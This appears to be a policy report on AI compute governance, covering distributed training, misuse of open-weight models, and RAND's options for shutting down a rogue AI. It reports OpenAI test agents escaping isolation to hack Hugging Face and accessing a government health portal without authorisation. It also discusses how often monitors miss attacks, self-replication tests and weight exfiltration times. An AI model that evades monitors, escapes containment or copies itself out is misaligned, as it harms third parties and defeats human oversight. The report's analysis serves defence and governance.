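Rahman concludes that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed threshold and produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. The $3.8 billion run is equivalent to only about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, the amount used to train GPT-4. If its 75,000 H100s were in one data center, they could do that much useful training in about eight days. Tripling the budget from $31 million to $91 million improves the result by only about a fifth.

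A model trained with the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP could still be dangerous. DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro came within six months of the best models in reasoning with less than half that much compute. Even the $31 million network would produce a model trained with the equivalent of nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's compute.

There is little evidence for the factors at the top of the table. Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 sites, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times the size and up to 250 times as many copies. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 FLOP. Under more cautious assumptions about splitting the model between sites, a network of 2,000 sites is worth about half as much. Covenant-72B is the best check so far. It did better than he had assumed, achieving 146-fold compression where his simulator had allowed 16-fold, but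 it used 20 sites, not 4,706. Newer methods may reduce the largest loss. *SPICE* (2026) describes one in which each site exchanges fewer numbers with more partners, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

Rahman gets his two-year limit by assuming that a treaty has slowed the whole field. A long run is pointless if a rival can start later with better chips and methods and finish first, and at today's rates of progress he puts the longest sensible run at about four and a half months. To reach 10^25 FLOP in that time, a developer would need more than five times as many chips, or at least $165 million of hardware. Rahman says that his configurations would pass the thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but the $31 million network would need more than nine months even if its chips never waited.

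The EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to register a cluster, and a company that sold such a model in the EU would still have to account for how it was trained, so describing $31 million as the price of evading the Act is also misleading. These costs matter for a future agreement that limits training itself.

### Closing the gap

Rahman considers bandwidth limits and internet monitoring poor remedies, since they would burden everyone and achieve little. He prefers a registry of chips with location checks. A distributed run needs more chips than a centralized one, so a registry that covers most chips makes it harder to set up a distributed run unnoticed. He rates the registry high against companies and private groups and medium against states. Its main weakness is that many existing chips can't run the location checks.

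He also wants registration rules to count memory as well as speed. Under a limit based on speed alone, a developer can use older chips with a lot of memory to train a larger model at each site. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would cut the largest model a site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. The cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by only about 50%, to roughly $46 million, which would not deter a well-funded company. The extra sites would be a bigger obstacle, because each one needs premises, equipment and staff.

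Any of those staff could report the project. Rahman would pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would do the same for violations of chip export rules, and he would extend it to unauthorized training. This could start sooner than any of his other proposals because it needs no new hardware. It would work poorly inside a foreign government's program, so he also proposes short-notice inspections, like the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022.

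Cloud companies pose a similar problem, because a developer could rent a modest number of chips from each of several providers. The US rule of November 2026 counts data centers that share work over a network as one. But each provider sees only its own part of the run, so enforcing the rule would probably require providers or officials to compare customer records.

The strongest objection to closing the gap is that the rules would have to reach far beyond the few companies that run the largest data centers. At 16 H100-equivalents per site, the world's 20 million could in principle fill more than a million sites, and the rules would cover universities and startups that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Rahman expects the burden on others to be small, because research workstations and ordinary eight-chip servers fall below the limit. That is a fair answer for small laboratories, but a university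 with 17 H100s in one cluster would have to register. Inspections and payments to informants are more intrusive than registration, and a government could use both against people it dislikes.

A state that broke an agreement could use smuggled chips. A network of 75,000 H100s would be enough for Rahman's largest run, and that is about a ninth of the computing power that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

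## Misuse with few chips: open-weight models and a biology model

Export limits and compute thresholds apply to hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, but someone can misuse an open-weight model with only enough chips to run one copy.

### Running a leading open model

Memory sets the minimum. To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. Some of the largest open-weight models of 2026 come from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company describes K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. It published the weights in July, and in November those of a successor of the same size, K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Most of K3's parameters are 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte each:

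2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

In practice the model takes somewhat more memory. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, the weights fill about 103 gigabytes on each of 16 Nvidia H200 chips, or 1.6 terabytes in all. The chips also need memory for the text they process.

Running K3 takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Kimi K3*, in the instructions for vLLM, a widely used program that runs models. In November the cloud company Spheron advertised eight of the closely related B300 for $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. It also offered 32 H100s, enough to run K3 on older hardware, for $70.40 an hour. These are spot prices, which are low because the provider can take the chips back at short notice.

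Slightly older models need less hardware. GMI Cloud, another vendor, lists eight H100s or H200s for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Eight H100s cost about $18 an hour at Spheron's price. A model's size also depends heavily on its number format. Amazon's Ergo, an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters released in December 2026, takes up 2.22 terabytes in a 16-bit format and 626 gigabytes in a 4-bit one, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*.

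Training such a model takes far more chips than running it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of K2.6, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would need about 4 million chip-hours to do this, or 1,900 chips for 90 days. Renting them would cost about $9 million at Spheron's price, not counting failed experiments. The eight chips that can run such a model would need about 57 years to train it.

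### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models reach a given capability later than closed ones, and this lag determines how long a dangerous capability stays behind closed developers' safeguards.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

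The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that need more than ten years of experience. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

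| Source | What it measured | Lag | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | July 2026 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months | July 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how different the tests are, but they leave it unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and later concluded that it had narrowed. But the estimate in the last row, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for the newer GLM-5.3 and falls within AISI's old range. One possible reason is that two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's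 center for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest American models.

None of these figures gives the lag in biology. AISI warns explicitly against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results.

### On a single gaming chip

When someone runs a model on their own consumer chip, no cloud company is in a position to notice. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single top gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, correctly answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI cautions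 that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer.

Ahmad Osman, a speaker cited in AI Engineer (2026), forecast that a future model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. He called this conservative, and it is later than Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months implies. If GLM-5.2 is about level with the closed models of February 2026, that lag would bring its capability to a gaming chip between August 2026 and February 2027, whereas Osman's date is about 21 months after February 2026. His slower pace may be right for some skills. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 64 billion parameters in a 4-bit format, about a fortieth as many as K3 has. Small models tend to do worse on specialist facts, which may matter more in biology than in programming.

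### Evo 2 and the threshold for biology

General models like Kimi K3 learn mostly from text and computer code. Evo 2, released in February 2025 by the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, and its partners, learned from DNA. It works like a language model but predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence instead of the next word. Researchers can use it to judge which mutations are likely to cause disease. In tests on variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1, it was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. People worry about models of this kind because they can also write new sequences.

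The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4 and well under half the figure for Kimi K2.5. The trained model takes about 80 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which fits on one H200.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one. The order doesn't explain the lower number, but the likely reason is that a model trained only on biological sequences can become one of the best in its field with far less compute than a general-purpose chatbot needs. Every biology model would have been far below the general threshold. Evo 2 was 45 times below it and 22 times above the biological one, but the order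 was no longer in force by the time the Arc Institute released the model. The EU's threshold doesn't cover Evo 2 either, because it applies to general-purpose models and is more than four times higher than the compute used to train Evo 2.

A threshold this low applies to very small clusters. Eight H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^23 FLOP in about a year, and 750 would reach it in four days. Inspectors could not find such runs by looking for large data centers, so the rule would depend on honest reporting, mostly by universities and drug companies.

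Evo 2's developers relied on a different safeguard. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants, out of the training data and then checked that the model performed poorly on such sequences. This protection is part of the model, so it remains when somebody downloads the weights. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so leaving out data makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

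Moonshot similarly removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, show the published model solving 81% of the problems in one hacking test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. This suggests only a modest reduction in hacking ability. The alternatives are weaker still for open models. A developer can't monitor users or block their accounts once the weights are public, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

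### What a laboratory trial found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that AI models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A beginner with a good protocol may still be unable to carry it out, and one trial has tested this.

The nonprofit research group Active Site ran the trial between June and August 2025 and published the results in 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble work with viruses. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this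 small.

The trial shows that AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they helped. So few people finished in either group that, by a standard calculation, the trial could reliably have detected only a rise to about 22%, more than three times the internet group's rate. It might easily have missed a doubling. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 times (less likely than without AI) to 2.6 times.

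The trial's models are also out of date, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Open models probably caught up with the best models of mid-2025 by around the end of that year, if the lag was the three or four months that Epoch AI measured. So the trial is fairly reassuring about beginners who use the weaker current open models, but it provides little evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also left out people with laboratory training, who might lack knowledge rather than skill.

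### Delaying the next model

Chip control can't recall a published model. Moonshot's license for K3.1 Pro lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and its two conditions apply only to large commercial users. Even if Moonshot withdrew the model, existing copies would keep working.

Governments can still delay the next dangerous model by limiting its developer's computing power, but the delay would probably be short. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM models trail the best closed models by only about four to seven months at hacking, perhaps partly because followers can learn from leaders' models and methods. By the Institute for Progress's figures for converting compute into time, halving such companies' compute would put them roughly one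 and a half to three months further behind.

Export controls also do nothing about open models from American companies. Amazon trained Ergo on its own clusters and ranks it first among open models in its private tests. To delay a model like that, the US government would have to restrict Amazon's training or its freedom to publish. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against one. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models, but it doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

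### Checking who rents the chips

Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. A small group would have to spend about $800,000 to buy the 32 H100s needed to run Kimi K3, at the $25,000 a chip typical of the smuggling cases, but could rent them for $70 an hour. Most would rent, so the rental company would know who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. It could refuse people on a watch list, cut off a customer at the request of the police, and keep records for investigators.

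In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The tenant checks in the November 2026 rule are meant only to find companies from embargoed countries that exceed the limit of about 758 H100s, which is enough for 23 copies of Kimi K3.

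A check aimed at misuse would have to cover far smaller rentals, and a rule based on chip speed would do this badly. The 16 H200s in the user's report would stay within even the strictest proposed limit, 16 H100-equivalents, because an H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. Rahman's proposed memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes would work better, since K3's weights alone need more than that. It would still miss the eight-chip servers that run models like Kimi K2.6, which thousands of ordinary businesses rent.

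Knowing who the customer is also doesn't reveal what they ask the model. Software can't tell a harmful question from a harmless one without reading it, and hospitals and law firms rent their own chips partly to keep their questions private. Companies that sell access to open models, rather than chips, could block dangerous requests much as closed developers do, because the requests pass through their servers. GMI Cloud and its competitor Together AI each offer more than 100 such models. A misuser turned away there could rent chips, give a false name, or use a provider in a country without such rules.

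Identity checks would therefore do most good for a limited time. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a closed model, an open model would match it about four to seven months later, and anyone who wanted to use it freely would then need to rent a server. Epoch AI estimates that the capability would reach a gaming chip 6 to 12 months after it first appeared, so the checks might be useful for only a few months. On Osman's slower timetable, they could be useful for more than a year. They would be a small burden on honest customers, which seems a good enough reason to adopt them, but they wouldn't stop a careful and patient group.

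### What defenders can do with the time

The best argument for delay and customer checks is that they give defenders more time to prepare, which is one reason AISI thinks the lag matters. Defenders have to be quick, because open models can already do some of an attacker's work cheaply. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had made the fixes public but had not yet sent them to users. The developers could shorten that interval with better procedures and no control over chips.

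Supporters of open models add that defenders need them too. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. For organizations that are slow to update their software, including many that people's lives depend on, Papadatos has the stronger argument.

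A few months' delay helps defenders less in biology than in software. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to everyone, but developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine or drug usually takes much longer than the open-weight lag. Some preparations can be made in that time. For example, companies that make DNA to order can improve their checks on what customers are ordering, and those checks apply whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

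## Cutting the hardware from under a runaway AI: RAND's study of the options

A misaligned AI system needs chips to run, so in principle people can stop it by turning the chips off. This is easier while the system is still running in its developer's data center, because the developer knows which machines to stop. If it has copied its weights to other people's machines, somebody has to find the copies first, and there could be thousands.

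### A system still in its developer's data center

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got around the restrictions. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers consider this the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

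The agents ran on chips that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could have stopped them at any time. It acted late because it didn't know it needed to. OpenAI writes in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a run of the same hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet, and took its first containment measures the next day.

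The June alert was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outsiders know less about that decision than about the attack itself. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

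Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not turn off the attacker's chips. It went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Even a government with a perfect registry of chips would not have noticed anything wrong, because the chips were in their usual place and their owner was running a routine test.

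OpenAI took even longer to notice another case. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health portal while looking for figures on drug spending. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

### The emergency stops that laboratories have built

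After the July incident, OpenAI began using an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

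On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether they should stop it. OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services and its monitoring had rated the alerts less serious than it should have.

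In November, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which it says can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how it works:

1. Each research job registers with Control Room and gets an identification number.
2. When the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
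3. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh. The system doesn't rely on the research job to obey a shutdown order, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If Control Room fails or someone attacks it, the software refuses all requests until the service recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI already applied this rule to its frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest.

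The 35 seconds start only when someone or something gives the order, and OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system. Control Room also stops a model's output without stopping the other programs in the job. This would matter if an agent had started copying its own weights. The weights of an open model such as Kimi K3 take up 1.4 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, copying them would take:

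1.4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

In 35 seconds, 0.3% of the file would get out, but in two and a half hours, 80% would. The September agent had only a narrow route to the internet, so it could not have sent that much. If a copying program was already running, OpenAI would have to cut the program's network connection separately.

A fast switch does little good if nobody knows when to use it. Anthropic has concentrated on detection. It ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring system ten times each. Axios reports that the system missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

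Both companies control their own systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of particularly powerful systems to maintain the ability to suspend or shut them down after certain incidents, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. As described there, the bill would leave the switch with the developer. Lawmakers may also struggle to find out whether a developer should have used it. When 31 lawmakers asked OpenAI for its logs of the July incident, the company did not hand them over.

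### How many copies could keep running

Control Room has no effect on a copy of a model running on somebody else's chips. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some evidence on whether a model could copy itself there. In tests of the skills needed for self-replication, two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests used simplified versions of individual steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to buy computing power. AISI thought real-world success was unlikely, because a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

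Even a fairly high success rate on each step gives a low one over a long sequence. A model that succeeded at each of ten steps 60% of the time would complete all ten in about 0.6% of attempts. But it could retry some steps, and many agents could try at once. The models AISI tested were also from 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without OpenAI noticing, though they were looking for answers to their test, not for somewhere to run copies of themselves.

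Suppose that a model does copy itself widely, and that governments then shut down almost all the world's AI chips. Epoch AI counted roughly 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If the model needs eight chips for each copy and keeps control of 0.1% of the total, the number of copies still running is:

15.7 million × 0.001 ÷ 8 ≈ 2,000

The table compares this with other groups of chips that a shutdown might miss, assuming that the AI could use all of them.

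| Chips still available to the AI | H100-equivalents | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| All chips outside the five largest American owners (29%) | 4.6 million | 570,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's median) | 660,000 | 82,500 |
| 0.1% of the world's chips | 15,700 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% of the world's chips | 1,570 | 200 |

The first two rows are far too high as forecasts, because owners use most of these chips for their own work and would notice losing them. But the rows show that shutting down Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would not be enough. Fewer copies of a larger model would fit on the same chips. Kimi K3 needs about 32 H100s, so 0.1% of the world's chips would run about 490 copies.

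A server can also run many agents from one copy of a model. If a server ran at a tenth of its theoretical speed, and the model used 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, the server could produce about 10,800 tokens a second. That is enough for 216 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, or about 430,000 agents on 2,000 servers.

Running so many servers would be difficult for the AI too. At November 2026 cloud prices, a server with eight H100s rents for about $18 an hour, so 2,000 of them would cost about $860,000 a day. The AI would have to earn or steal that much, or break into machines and keep their owners from noticing. Identity checks on people who rent chips would help here, as they would against human misusers.

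### A nuclear pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do about an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government. He considers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

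One option is to set off nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which creates sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. Near its peak, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long and destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up higher voltages.

A building with metal siding and no windows would weaken the pulse inside about tenfold, leaving 50 volts in the same wire, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how many chips would survive is to set off a real pulse.

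The number of warheads is another problem. One explosion gives more than 75% of the peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take:

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

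Power grids are probably more vulnerable than the chips because their wires are very long. Cutting the power would hurt the AI, but it would also hurt hospitals, water systems and the people trying to fight the AI. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists power plants among the things such a pulse could shut down. Data centers often have their own generators, so they might keep running when nearby homes lose power. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

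Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse might work only if the chips proved vulnerable, the United States had enough warheads, the damage hurt the AI more than it hurt people, and no other nuclear power struck back. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. If officials knew which data centers the AI was using, they could cut power to those sites instead.

### Shutting down the internet

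Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer examines three ways to shut it down.

The largest networks constantly exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But to do this, the US government would need to control nearly all of these networks at the same time, and many of them belong to foreign companies.

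A second method would disable the domain name system, which turns names such as web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the United States would have a better chance of getting cooperation. But many other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numbers itself and do without the names.

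Cutting physical connections would be more thorough. More than 1,500 internet exchange points link networks to one another, and companies had laid or planned more than 600 undersea cables by early 2025. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But private links and satellites would remain, and Vermeer thinks complete disconnection would be physically impossible in the time available.

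A partial shutdown could still be useful. If it slowed the connection in the earlier example to a hundredth of its speed, copying Kimi K3's weights would take about 13 days instead of three hours. But eight chips in one server can run a model without an outside connection, so existing copies would keep working. Vermeer likewise says that all three methods might contain the AI but could not remove it. People would then have to find the remaining copies without the internet.

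### Sending another AI after it

Vermeer also considers two kinds of AI that could fight a rogue system. One kind, "digital vermin," would be programs that copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to adapt fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Their makers could include an off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

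A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It would need to be good at breaking into computers and remain under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements conflict, since a tightly restricted system may lose to one with no restrictions. The hunter would have a big advantage in computing power, because it could have whole data centers while the rogue AI would have to gather chips from wherever it could.

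Hardware control could strengthen that advantage by keeping chips away from the rogue AI. In the example above, the defenders could have up to a thousand times as much computing power as the surviving copies. But to use it, they would have to turn their data centers back on, and someone would first have to check that no copy of the rogue AI remained there.

Vermeer thinks counter-AI is more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but he calls it highly speculative and notes that the new AI could itself get out of control. His paper is a preliminary analysis and reports no tests. It covers only options with worldwide reach, so it leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and contains little about what many governments could achieve by shutting down data centers together. Vermeer thinks planning with other countries before a crisis could make such responses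 possible.

### When nobody knows who is attacking

Shutting down a rogue AI also depends on recognizing that the attacker is an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how people might respond without knowing this. RAND ran it four times in 2025, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. Of about 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts.

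In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world. The participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not easily do both. Mistaking a rogue AI for a Chinese attack could start a war and lose the cooperation needed to shut the AI down.

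The exercise can't show how likely such confusion is, because its designers withheld the attacker's identity. But the Hugging Face case is a reason to take it seriously. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later, after searching its records. An AI that had left its developer's data center might not produce such clear records, and its developer might have reasons to stay quiet.

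Participants thought some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. This is an advantage of hardware control, since officials can cut off a data center without first deciding whether a government or an AI is using it, though they still have to know which data center to cut off.

### What has to exist before the crisis

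The most basic preparation for a shutdown would be an inventory of the places where an AI could run. Large data centers are easy to list, but even the strictest proposed registry would leave out eight-chip servers, which can run many leading open models. Such a server uses about 10 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on an office building's electricity bill.

Officials also need legal authority to order a shutdown. Smith and colleagues' participants wanted to shut down infected systems but were unsure how the government could do this with the companies that own them. Some of the equipment would belong to foreign companies, over which the US government has less power. A law would have to specify who can give the order, what evidence they need and how a company can challenge it, since shutting down a cloud company would also cut off innocent customers. Built-in licenses could make the order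 easier to enforce on chips that have them.

The people who would carry out a shutdown order need to practice. OpenAI's staff knew about the September agent within minutes but took hours to stop one training run. Stopping several cloud companies' data centers in different countries would involve far more people, many of whom would worry about shutting everything down for a false alarm. Regular drills could show how long a shutdown takes, which customers lose service and whether the machines stay off. Developers could also let outside testers try to defeat systems such as Control Room.

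Essential services would also have to survive. Participants in the RAND exercise asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for communications that the rogue AI could not have compromised. They also wanted a channel to China set up in advance. Without backups, officials might hesitate to shut down data centers on which hospitals depend. And if officials can reach data center operators only over the internet, they can't shut it down before asking the operators to turn off their chips.

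## Attacking data centers: the proposal for mutual sabotage between states

A government can order companies on its own territory to switch off their chips, but it has no such power over a rival state's data centers. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

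### How the deterrence would work

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate all the others, perhaps by developing weapons that neutralize their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and would therefore avoid bidding for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

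MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would act first to stop a project it feared. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They add that the threat could work even if the victim never learned who was responsible for the sabotage.

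A state would start with the mildest measures and escalate if its rival carried on:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on a data center or its power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the data center.

For mutual sabotage to work as a deterrent, states must be able to detect and damage a rival's dangerous AI project, and the rival must believe the threat and know roughly what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are vulnerable enough today. The hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most AI companies' security is so weak that a capable state could spy on them.

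Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. AI that merely assists human researchers would not cross it. They also want states to discuss their red lines, accept inspections and location checks on chips, and avoid fortifying data centers in ways that look like preparation to seek dominance. The original paper recommends building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill few civilians.

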